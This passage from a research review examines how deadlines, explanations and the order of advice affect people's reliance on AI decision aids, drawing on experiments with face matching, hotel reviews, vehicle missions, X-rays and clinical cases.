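The system's answer improved people's accuracy more after two seconds of viewing than after ten (p = 0.005), but the difference was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. The interaction between viewing time and advice had a partial eta squared of 0.03, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation that the experiment's other effects did not explain. People also changed their answers slightly more often after two seconds than after ten, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. In every condition, their accuracy was far below the system's 92.3%.

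Hua and colleagues describe the extra changes as greater reliance, but they also point out that hurried participants had more wrong answers to change. That seems to explain most of the increase. The share of answers changed, divided by the share of first answers that were wrong, was 48% at two seconds, 49% at five and 46% at ten. Because the system was nearly always right, participants whose first answer was wrong nearly always disagreed with it. Hurried participants therefore disagreed with the system more often, but they were hardly more likely to change their answers when they did.

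Their confidence made a much larger difference. When the system was right, people switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had been guessing and 6.7% of those where they had felt definite. When it was wrong, the figures were 33% and 6.7%. People who know they are guessing seem quite willing to change their answers, which supports the doubt raised earlier about the prediction from anchoring that hurried people will keep their first answers in the AI-after order.

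Hua and colleagues expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors, but found no statistically significant increase (p = 0.29). After people saw the wrong advice, their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its starting level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. Because the system made only two errors at each viewing time, the experiment can't rule out that hurry makes people accept more of them. An earlier experiment by the same team produced the expected pattern but no significant effects, possibly because the face test was too easy.

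*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels acted as drone pilots and decided whether to attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of morally difficult ones. The researchers had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but they report no effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates.

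That is weak evidence against overreliance, because Salatino and colleagues analysed how often people attacked, not how often they agreed with the AI. If hurried participants had followed more recommendations to attack and also more to hold fire, the overall attack rate might not have changed. Participants did feel slightly less responsible for their decisions under pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 71 when they had four seconds to decide and 73 when they had fifteen. The AI's presence had a larger effect, as ratings averaged 69 with it and 75 without it.

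Evidence that people rely more on AI when hurried is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports greater reliance among hurried pathologists, but the luggage experiment with the mouse-over search found no such increase, and the face-matching result may owe more to worse first answers than to greater deference. Some researchers nevertheless treat the link as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" for it, including the face-matching experiment, and relies on it to validate a new measure of how much programmers depend on AI. The programmers had either one hour or four, and a valid measure should give higher scores to those with one. But a measure could do that by picking up either worse first answers or greater deference.

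### Why more compliance helps with one aid and hurts with another

Rice and colleagues found opposite results for reliable and unreliable aids, as the accuracy formula for yes-or-no decisions implies. Following an aid more often improves accuracy only if most of the objections this prevents would have been mistaken.

If an operator overrules an aid in 20 of 100 cases and the aid is right in 95 of the 100, at least 15 of her overrides must be wrong. If the aid is right in only 60, all 20 overrides could be correct.

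In the face-matching experiment, participants advised by an accurate aid switched from a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times across all trials, and from a right answer to a wrong one 138 times. If the aid had been right only half the time, the same willingness to switch would probably have made them less accurate, because most of their first answers were right and bad advice would have contradicted many more of them.

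Whether a person should follow an aid also depends on how accurate they would be without it, and a deadline lowers that accuracy. In the luggage experiment with the mouse-over search, the aid was right for 85% of the bags. People's accuracy, averaged over bags with and without the aid, was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. Following every recommendation would therefore have lowered the ten-second group's accuracy by about five percentage points and raised the five-second group's by about one. The case for following the aid is stronger if missing a weapon is worse than searching a harmless bag, because the aid missed only one weapon in 30.

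With enough time, people may also learn to resist a poor aid. In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis, van Rossum (2025) asked 74 people to judge patterns resembling QR codes, with advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some participants had an AI adviser and others a human one. When people had enough time, they tended to disagree with the AI that was right 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this tendency, but it did not make people rely more on the more accurate AI. With the human adviser, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was right 80% of the time.

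To see how advice affected decisions, van Rossum fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up from a starting point until it reaches the threshold for one answer. Advice mainly shifted the starting point, so people leaned towards the recommended answer before they had weighed the pattern itself. A deadline that strengthens this initial bias does the most harm when the advice is poor and the person could have done better alone. The aversion to the 60% AI was not necessarily wise, though, since advice that is right 60% of the time still beats a coin toss. Losing that aversion would hurt only participants who could beat 60% without help.

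## Experiments that vary both the explanation and the deadline

The experiments described so far did not include explanations. Adding them creates a design problem, because a deadline tends to lower accuracy whether or not the AI gives reasons. If people who get explanations do badly under a deadline, the explanations may not be the cause.

In the master's thesis *From Recommendations to Decisions*, 94 people played an educational puzzle game for eight minutes. Of the players who had no AI recommendations, 42.4% finished, compared with 13.1% of those who had them. The thesis attributes the lower completion rate to time pressure, but every group had the same eight minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether the deadline mattered. The recommendations may have distracted people, and might have distracted them just as much with an hour to play.

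*SketchXplain* (2026) describes a test of sketches as explanations for an AI that recognises facial expressions. Everyone again had a tight time limit, and the researchers acknowledge that the differences between kinds of explanation may shrink when people think slowly.

### What an interaction looks like

Researchers need at least four conditions to test whether a deadline changes an explanation's effect: a long and a short time limit, each with and without the explanation. Suppose a hospital runs this experiment with emergency physicians and measures the percentage of correct decisions. The first row of the table gives invented results for a two-minute limit, and the other rows give three possible results for a 30-second limit.

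| Time limit | Recommendation only | With explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| 30 seconds, benefit unchanged | 74 | 80 | +6 |
| 30 seconds, benefit lost | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| 30 seconds, explanation does harm | 74 | 70 | −4 |

The interaction is the explanation's effect at 30 seconds minus its effect at two minutes. It is 0 in the first case, −6 in the second and −10 in the third. In all three, physicians with explanations do worse when they have less time. Researchers who gave everyone an explanation would see that drop but couldn't tell whether the explanation was still helping.

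A modest experiment can also easily miss an interaction. If each person works in only one of four equal groups, the standard error for the interaction is twice that for the explanation's average effect. Researchers therefore need four times as many people to detect a six-point interaction as to detect a six-point average effect.

Testing the deadline's effect separately in people with and without explanations does not show whether the two effects differ, even if only one is statistically significant. For example, if a deadline lowers scores by six points with explanations (p = 0.04) and by five without them (p = 0.08), it has hurt both groups about equally.

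### Hotel reviews with highlighted words or generated reasons

The first version of *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) studied financial stakes rather than time pressure. In it, 85 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Workers who faced the largest financial penalty for wrong answers corrected more of their own errors after correct advice than workers on fixed pay did. The August 2025 version has 302 participants and tests explanations under a time limit as well as with money at risk.

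People judged each review before and after seeing the AI's label. The label came alone, with highlighted words, or with a short text from ChatGPT. Each person worked without pressure, with a bonus that shrank for wrong answers, and under the 30-second bonus limit.

The AI's label was wrong for half the reviews, so following it more often would not in itself change accuracy. With an AI that is right half the time, the accuracy formula for two-option choices reduces to:

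Accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of right labels followed − share of wrong labels followed)

Final answers were right 55% of the time without time pressure and 52% with the time limit. People therefore followed right labels about ten percentage points more often than wrong ones without the limit, and only about four points more often with it. Their first answers, given before they saw any advice, were right 52% and 51% of the time, respectively. This is close to guessing, so a deadline could not lower their accuracy much.

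Those accuracies are probably averages over all 302 people. The paper gives the same figures for all three explanation groups, which can't be right because it also reports that the group with generated text differed significantly from the other two.

The two reliance ratios show more clearly what changed. One measures how often people corrected their errors after right advice, and the other how often they kept right answers after wrong advice. The table shows the average change in each ratio compared with no time pressure. Asterisks mark changes that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

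| Explanation | Errors corrected, time limit | Right answers kept, time limit | Errors corrected, money at risk | Right answers kept, money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Lower | Little change | Lower |
| Highlighted words | Lower | Lower | Higher | Little change |
| Generated text | Lower* | Lower* | Lower | Lower* |

Without time pressure, people who read the generated text did better on both ratios than people who saw only the label. They lost that advantage under the time limit. The adjusted p-values for the drops were 0.028 for errors corrected and 0.009 for right answers kept.

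Haduong and Smith compare this to choking, when an anxious athlete performs badly under pressure, and suggest that hurried people leaned on the AI. One participant wrote that in the timed reviews they "just went with" the AI's decision. The ratios don't quite fit that account, because someone who simply defers to the AI will abandon more right answers but also correct more errors, since half of the labels are right. In both groups with explanations, the share of errors corrected also fell. Hurried people seem to have become worse at choosing when to change their minds.

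Lack of time can't be the only reason people gave up right answers either. People took longer to decide when money was at risk, but those given generated text still kept fewer of their right answers.

The generated text also gave readers little to check, since ChatGPT wrote a justification for whichever label the prompt named. One text called a review deceptive because it "overly praises the hotel without mentioning any potential downsides". Many happy guests write reviews like that, so another minute would not have helped a reader decide whether this one was deceptive. The highlighting was no better as evidence. In one example, it marked the word "is" as a sign that a review was genuine.

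The experiment also doesn't show what happens when people have too little time, as when a physician has ten seconds to check a paragraph that takes 15. Participants averaged 20 seconds under the 30-second limit and 30 seconds without it, so most of them had time left over. They sped up in response to a timer and a bonus whose conditions they could have met at a slower pace.

The regressions are less informative than the averages. They associate pressure with about 3% lower accuracy, in relative terms, and about 15% fewer right answers kept. The estimate for errors corrected is about 10% lower, but the interval runs from 24% lower to 5% higher, so there may have been no change. The models combine time and money pressure in a single variable, so they don't isolate the effect of the deadline. They also have no interaction term, so they don't test the main question of whether the deadline hurt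 people with generated text more than people with none.

In the same regressions, people with higher scores for trust in the AI corrected fewer of their own errors and kept more of their right answers, the opposite of what you would expect from people who trust it more. Higher scores may actually indicate less trust, but the result is still a reason not to rely heavily on these regressions.

### A more transparent aid for managing vehicles

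Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. They compared a less transparent display with a more transparent one, so everyone had some insight into the aid.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes the displays in a later version of the task. Participants compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot them, and a percentage showed how much each of these mattered on that mission. Rain and other conditions on the route could change the scores. The less transparent display showed how the aid had weighed the three qualities. The more transparent one also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each quality. Its bar graphs showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and how much each had changed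 the score.

A person could check these graphs against the map. If the aid had overlooked rain on a route, it got the score wrong, and the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. The cost-benefit account predicts that an explanation like this can help if comparing the map with the graph takes less effort than working out the scores from scratch.

Tatasciore and Loft found that when people had only 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and felt a higher workload. The more transparent display improved accuracy, and people trusted the aid more and found it easier to use, but it did not offset the harm of the shorter limit. This matches the row of the physician's table where the explanation's benefit is unchanged. Hurried people do worse overall, but they still do better with the explanation than without it.

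Tatasciore and Loft describe transparency as helping and time pressure as hurting, without one cancelling the other. This contradicts the claim that explanations become useless under a deadline. If people had ignored the extra information at 12 seconds, they should have been equally accurate with both displays. The shorter limit would then have reduced accuracy more for people with the more transparent display, because they would have lost its benefit.

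An explanation mitigates the harm done by a short deadline only if it helps more at 12 seconds than at 25. One that helps equally at both is still useful to someone in a hurry, so "did not mitigate" does not mean "did not help".

Transparency may have failed to offset the deadline because it mainly improved a different part of the decision from the one the deadline impaired. Salatino and colleagues report that people in this experiment detected fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter limit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which discusses the same experiment, attributes the benefit of transparency more to people accepting right advice than to their rejecting wrong advice.

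A follow-up experiment suggests that hurry was not why people failed to catch errors with the display. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students had up to 25 seconds for every mission, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The more transparent display clearly increased how often they accepted correct advice, by 0.70 standard deviations among those who were not shown the aid's confidence and by 0.57 among those who were. It made no detectable difference to how often they rejected wrong advice. Even with the longer limit, people apparently used the graphs to reassure themselves about good advice and seldom to spot bad advice.

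The benefit of transparency also varies between experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues found that the more transparent display made decisions faster but no more accurate, although an analysis combining their laboratory's experiments on this task showed gains in both speed and accuracy. More information therefore doesn't always slow down a hurried person. The graph may speed up decisions by saving people some of the arithmetic.

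*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency improved accuracy among people with better control of their attention but not among those with poorer control. An average that doesn't change under a deadline could therefore include some people who still benefit and others who have stopped benefiting.

### Picture puzzles and job applications

In the master's thesis *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) asked 239 people to look for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures. An AI suggested whether he was there. The puzzles stood in for complicated medical scans in which a doctor may have to find a small tumour. Half of each person's decisions had a time limit. One group saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw the AI's confidence, mock-up highlighting on the picture, or both.

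The time limit made people less accurate, less confident and more likely to follow the AI's suggestions. The highlighting also made them more likely to follow the AI, and it made them faster, but it did not increase the number of right answers. Greinecker reports these effects separately and does not report that the deadline changed the effect of the explanations, or the reverse.

The highlighting increased agreement mainly when the AI correctly classified Waldo as present and when it wrongly classified him as absent. A person can check a "present" answer by looking at the marked spot, but checking an "absent" answer takes much more work, because highlighting cannot prove it and the person has to search the whole picture. Faster agreement does no harm when the AI has correctly found Waldo, but it leads to errors when he is wrongly classified as absent, which would explain why accuracy did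 not improve overall. For a doctor, wrongly accepting "no tumour" because the screen shows some highlighting is the more dangerous mistake.

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, studied a task that allows more checking. Participants acted as recruiters and compared two-page résumés with a list of criteria for a job at a car company. Each person judged 16 résumés, half of them from suitable candidates. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the résumés. Some people also saw a heatmap that shaded words more darkly the more weight the AI gave them.

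Two of their five experiments, 2a and 2b, differed only in the time allowed for reviewing each résumé. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Experiment | No advice | Advice only | Advice with heatmap | Effect of heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 70.6 | 73.7 | 74.4 | +0.7 |
| 2b, different time allowance | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 | +0.8 |

The heatmap's effect differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point between the two experiments. Differences between their samples could have hidden a small interaction. But the heatmap hardly helped in either experiment, so there was almost no benefit that a change in time could remove. The vehicle task also showed no change, but there transparency helped at the outset.

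Wrong advice affected accuracy far more than the time allowance or the heatmap did. Averaged over people with and without heatmaps, decisions in experiment 2a were correct 78.4% of the time after correct advice and 61.1% after wrong advice. In experiment 2b, the figures were 76.9% and 62.1%. In another experiment, Cecil and colleagues replaced the heatmap with bar charts showing how well a candidate met each criterion. These should be much easier to check against a résumé, but accuracy was only 74.3% with the charts, compared with 72.6% without them.

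### Lost benefit, harm or no change

The evidence that time pressure can remove an explanation's benefit comes from the generated text in the hotel-review experiment. People who read it had an advantage without pressure but lost it under the time limit. This supports the idea but doesn't establish it, because Haduong and Smith did not test the interaction between the text and the time limit. Money also produced part of the same loss.

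The evidence that a deadline makes explanations harmful is weaker. Under the time limit, people who saw highlighted words in hotel reviews had lower average ratios than people who saw only the label, but the differences were not statistically significant. The Waldo highlighting made people accept false reassurance more often, but Greinecker does not attribute this to the time limit.

Explanations can make people less able to distinguish right AI predictions from wrong ones even without a shorter deadline. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of AI-written explanation with a prediction alone, without varying the time limit. People followed right predictions more than wrong ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw no explanation. So when a hurried person follows a wrong recommendation that comes with persuasive text,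 hurry may be only part of the reason, or not a reason at all.

The vehicle task provides the best evidence that explanations can still help under a deadline, and it differs from the hotel reviews in practice and format as well as explanation quality. In the 2025 version, participants completed 150 missions and learned after each one whether they and the aid had been right. The graphs always appeared in the same place and showed the same kinds of information. With that much practice, people can learn where to look, so a display that would take a newcomer half a minute may take them a few seconds. A generated paragraph is new in each case and has to be read from scratch, so practice probably does less to make it usable in 12 seconds.

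## Evidence on whether hurried people read explanations

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy scores alone whether anyone read an explanation. Suppose emergency physicians with a 30-second limit are equally accurate with and without a paragraph explaining the AI's recommendation. They may have skipped the paragraph, read it and found nothing they could check, or learned something from it but lost as much by spending less time on the patient.

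Researchers have tried to observe reading more directly by timing decisions, tracking eye movements, counting clicks on optional explanations and listening to people think aloud. None of the studies of explanations below compared how much people read under long and short deadlines, so they provide no direct evidence that deadlines make people skip explanations. They mostly show how people treat explanations when they can take their time.

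### Decision times

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 doctors, nurses and other healthcare professionals whether to admit or discharge ten fictional patients with cancer and COVID-19. An AI tool recommended an action and gave a severity score. For the last five patients, participants also saw an explanation made up of a bar chart of the factors behind the score and a plot comparing the patient with earlier patients. Participants had no time limit. The table shows the median time per decision.

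| Participant's decision | Recommendation and score only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues attribute the quick agreements to overreliance on the explanations. They concede that participants may also have sped up through practice or lost interest, since they always saw the patient cases with explanations second.

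A simpler reading is that agreeing is easier, because someone whose own judgment matches the recommendation doesn't have to find grounds for overruling it. People also probably agree with the recommendation more often when the patient is straightforward, and those patients take less time anyway. Under this reading, agreement should be faster even without an explanation. It was 13 seconds faster, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

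The tool was wrong about only two of the ten patients, and the agreement rates that Wysocki and colleagues report imply that about 86% of agreements were with correct recommendations. Accepting those recommendations quickly is not overreliance. When the tool was wrong, 15 of the 23 participants followed it without an explanation and 11 with one, which is the opposite of what the overreliance account predicts. Each figure comes from a single patient, though, so the difference may be due more to the patients than to the explanation.

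*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) provides a better test because timing started after people had formed their own view. The analysis covers 283 people who predicted online whether university students would drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. Some saw only the suggestion, and others also saw highlighted data, a bar chart or a written explanation.

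People took 54% as long to give their second answer when the AI agreed with their first as when it disagreed. The difference was similar for every kind of explanation and for people who had no explanation. Agreement can therefore roughly halve decision time when there is no explanation to read, and the gap between 38 and 84 seconds is not in itself a sign of overreliance.

The simpler reading does not explain why the gap in median time between agreeing and disagreeing with the tool was 46 seconds with an explanation but 13 seconds without one. Perhaps the healthcare professionals studied the charts mainly when the tool contradicted them. But Wysocki and colleagues do not report testing whether the two gaps differ, and the gaps may partly reflect differences between fast and slow participants. Nine participants spent less than six minutes on all ten patients, an average of under 36 seconds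 per patient. If they also agreed with the tool most often, they would have lowered the median for agreements.

Spillner and colleagues also tested whether participants read the explanations. In one explanation, they hid an instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI, and 87% of the participants who saw that case did not follow it. Participants had little reason to read closely, because this was the easiest case and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Some may have noticed the instruction and decided it was a mistake.

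People paid some attention to explanations. They took about four times as long over their second answer with a written explanation as with none, about three times as long with a bar chart and about twice as long with highlighting. But in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Those quick answers were no worse. Final answers were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20, probably because people spend longer on hard cases. A short decision time may therefore mean that someone needed only a glance.

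More time with an explanation also did not mean better checking. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched to the advice 76.7% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong and their first answer was right. They apparently took in enough of the text to be persuaded, but could hardly tell good advice from bad.

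Explanations can slow people down. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues found that ship navigators took longer to understand an automated collision-avoidance system when its display showed the reasoning behind its decisions. The 34 navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations with four levels of transparency. More transparency helped them understand the situation better without increasing their mental workload, but the researchers advise caution about using such displays when time is critical.

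The navigators in the experiment were asked to interpret the display, so they had little reason to skip any of it. An officer on a ship's bridge with seconds to avoid a collision could ignore the displayed reasoning and look out of the window. The experiment shows that reading the reasoning takes time, which makes skipping it tempting, but it does not show that hurried navigators skip it.

The format of an explanation also affects how long people need. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 clinicians difficult lung cases and an AI's diagnosis, explained with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Clinicians took longest with flowcharts. Format made no significant difference to accuracy, but accuracy was too high to leave much room for one, averaging 97.5% with a reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one. The 90-second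 limit for reviewing each case ended before the AI's diagnosis appeared, and the clinicians were instructed to examine the explanation. The times therefore indicate which formats people could read under a tight deadline if they chose to.

### Eye movements

Eye tracking can separate time spent looking at an explanation from time spent looking at the rest of the screen. If someone's eyes never land on a paragraph, they have not read it, but a person can look at a chart without understanding it.

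In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor examined a mannequin, read the patient's chart and prescribed doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription. For two of the six patients, the AI recommended a dangerously high or low dose.

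Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, making an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), compared with 704 when the advice was safe. Nagendran and colleagues found no significant increase in attention to the explanations, and conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect doctors from bad advice.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a rise of about 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. The doctors did not ignore the explanations, since each one drew at least three times as much gaze as expected by chance for its size.

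The explanations also gave doctors little help in spotting an unsafe dose. Nagendran and colleagues used the same four explanations for a patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so a doctor who read every word would have found no new warning when the dose was unsafe.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on all 38 doctors in the same simulation, including those without usable gaze data. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe dose recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, so a doctor could probably reject them on sight. Festor and colleagues state that nobody was under time pressure, and the doctors with gaze data took more than five minutes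 per patient on average.

In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with the number of times their eyes fixated on it. A busy doctor who praises an explanation in a survey may therefore have barely looked at it, although a useful chart might deserve a high rating after one glance.

An explanation that tells people where to look may affect their gaze more. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI gave its answer for each X-ray and was wrong on six. Half the participants could click to open a card naming the part of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for there.

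When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card moved their gaze between the AI's answer and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds instead of 4.3) but spent the same share of their time on it, so they were taking longer overall. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 51.2% without the card. Han and colleagues do not treat that difference as evidence of better diagnosis, and they warn that frequent switching could reflect uncertainty or a more demanding screen.

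This is the clearest sign in these studies that an explanation can lead people to inspect the evidence. People spent less than a second longer on the X-ray, which even a short deadline might allow. But opening and reading the card also takes time, and Han and colleagues did not test whether people would still do that with only a few seconds to decide.

### Clicks on optional explanations

Some systems show an explanation only when the user clicks to open it. Users who don't click can't have read it, so the number who click is an upper limit on the number who read it.

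In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), pathologists and trainees searched 48 images of brain tumours for dividing cells. An AI marked possible ones with boxes. Right-clicking a box opened a card with a heatmap, the AI's confidence, a chart of cell subtypes and ten similar examples.

The 29 participants who used the AI turned it on for 99% of the images, but on average opened the card for 14.5% of its recommendations. Fourteen never opened a card, and four opened more than half of theirs. Cards stayed open for an average of 4.3 seconds, long enough to read a confidence score but not to study ten examples.

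Gu and colleagues did not vary the time allowed, so these figures show how rarely people open explanations even without an experimental deadline. A pathologist can judge a marked cell by looking at it, which may take less effort than opening and interpreting the card. The cost-benefit account predicts that people will skip an explanation in that situation, so the figures do not show that the pathologists were careless.

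People also leave explanations closed for reasons unrelated to time. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) reports why nine people never opened the explanations for a computer's hints. Four saw no need for an explanation, three had not noticed the button, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. Only the last reason closely resembles a hurried physician's. If the explanation appears automatically, people don't have to notice a button, but they can still close it. When the software warned ten users that they were closing the explanation too early, seven closed it anyway.

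### What clinicians say as they decide

Clicks and gaze don't reveal why someone disregards an explanation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians decided about one patient without AI and saw an AI recommendation for each of the other three. The first recommendation appeared alone, the second with a chart of the patient data behind it, and the third with a chart comparing alternative treatments.

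Explanations improved clinicians' opinion of the AI more than they changed treatment. Clinicians rated the AI's effect on their confidence about one point higher on a seven-point scale when the recommendation came with a chart of patient data than when it came alone. But they chose the AI's full recommendation about 42% of the time with or without an explanation. They would have matched it 33% of the time without seeing it.

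Seven of the clinicians never let the AI influence their decisions. They had usually settled on a treatment from the patient's data, and in three of their 21 decisions with the AI they did not mention its recommendation. When they did discuss it, they tended to criticise it without reconsidering their own plan. They disregarded the explanation because they trusted their own judgment, and a longer deadline would not change that.

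Twelve others accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected the rest, and this group made the most use of the explanations. One clinician gave up a plan to restart a blood-pressure drug after seeing from the chart that few colleagues would have done so. Another rejected the AI's advice because the chart showed no sensible link between a blood test and the treatment. Clinicians had to read the chart to reason this way, and that took effort. They rated cases as harder with the chart of alternatives than with no AI, and one said that guessing at the AI's reasons took "a little bit more mental energy".

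These clinicians were more willing to follow a recommendation they doubted when the patient seemed stable than when the patient was getting worse. This suggests that pressure doesn't always make people defer to the AI, though a deteriorating patient raises the stakes as well as shortening the time.

Thinking aloud has a drawback for studying hurry because talking slows people down, and those who know a researcher is listening may read more carefully than they would on a ward. Sivaraman and colleagues' sessions were 20- to 50-minute video calls with no real patient waiting. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) identifies a separate problem in urgent care, where deciding when to show an AI recommendation is a barrier to using one at all.

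### How deadlines change where people look

The closest evidence on deadlines comes from experiments without AI explanations. In *Time to Pay Attention?*, people chose between a sure outcome and a gamble while researchers tracked their eyes. As a deadline approached, people more often looked at only one option. They also relied more on cues in their peripheral vision to decide where to look first.

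*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* reports a similar change with a one-second limit. Without time pressure, people made an average of 5.7 fixations on the risky option and 4.1 on the certain one. With one second to decide, they made 2.3 and 2.7. Some drop was inevitable because ten fixations don't fit into a second, but fixations fell by 60% on the risky option and only 34% on the certain one, so a larger share went to the certain option.

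Hurried people also looked at less in the mouse-over luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues. If a deadline can make people ignore one of two options, it could easily make them ignore an optional paragraph. But they might notice a brightly coloured explanation next to the recommendation before they look at the patient's chart. Repeating Han and colleagues' X-ray experiment with a tight and a generous time limit would show how often people still open the card and whether they look back at the X-ray after reading it.

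## Experiments that show the recommendation before or after a first answer

People in a hurry may not read an explanation, but a designer can still choose whether to show them the AI's output before or after they give their own answer.

### The two orders without a deadline

When people can take as long as they like, asking them to answer first tends to make them accept less of an AI's bad advice, but also less of its good advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some versions of the screen showed its suggestion immediately. Three others made people answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. People followed 64% of the wrong suggestions when they appeared immediately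 and 48% with the three slower versions.

Overall, though, they found the right ingredient about equally often, in 56% of meals with the immediate versions and 57% with the slower ones. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, those figures imply that after a right suggestion people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the immediate versions and 67% with the slower ones. With the slower versions, people probably rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. The results pool all three slower versions, so they don't isolate the effect of asking for a first answer.

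The clinical-imaging experiment in *Who Goes First?* compared only the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start (the AI-before group), and eight saw it after recording their own answers (the AI-after group). When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-before group reported it 71% of the time and the AI-after group 65% (p = 0.07). On findings that experts seldom dispute, the AI-before group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Across all findings, the AI-before group was 91% accurate and the AI-after group 90%.

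The AI-after radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step added no measurable time. That may be because people who have made up their minds spend little time on the AI's output. The groups were also small, and individual averages ranged from just over a minute per image to more than six. The AI-after group still felt slowed down, rating the AI's help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the AI-before group.

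Everett, Bunning and colleagues also found only a small difference between the orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which tested 70 clinicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave it second, and 75% when clinicians had only their usual resources. In both orders, the AI also wrote a summary comparing the clinician's assessment with its own, which may have affected accuracy more than the order did.

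### The alien puzzles

Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders with and without time pressure. Participants chose a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens, which had their own symptoms and treatment rules.

In one puzzle, the alien has thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Under another, the combination of migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure calls for tranquillisers. The AI recommends tranquillisers and gives low blood pressure as its reason. A participant can check this by finding the rule that links brain fog to low blood pressure, then confirming that the alien has the other three symptoms in the tranquilliser rule.

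That check shows that tranquillisers would work, but not that they are the best choice. Vitamins would also work on this alien, but they are a worse choice because they treat fewer of its symptoms. If the AI had recommended vitamins, its explanation would have passed the same kind of check. To catch the mistake, the participant would have had to work through the other medicines, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

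The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an inferior medicine that still worked in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's accuracy was 70%. Swaroop and colleagues count following either an inferior or a wrong recommendation as overreliance. About half of these bad recommendations named a medicine that worked, and the explanation gave people little help in rejecting those.

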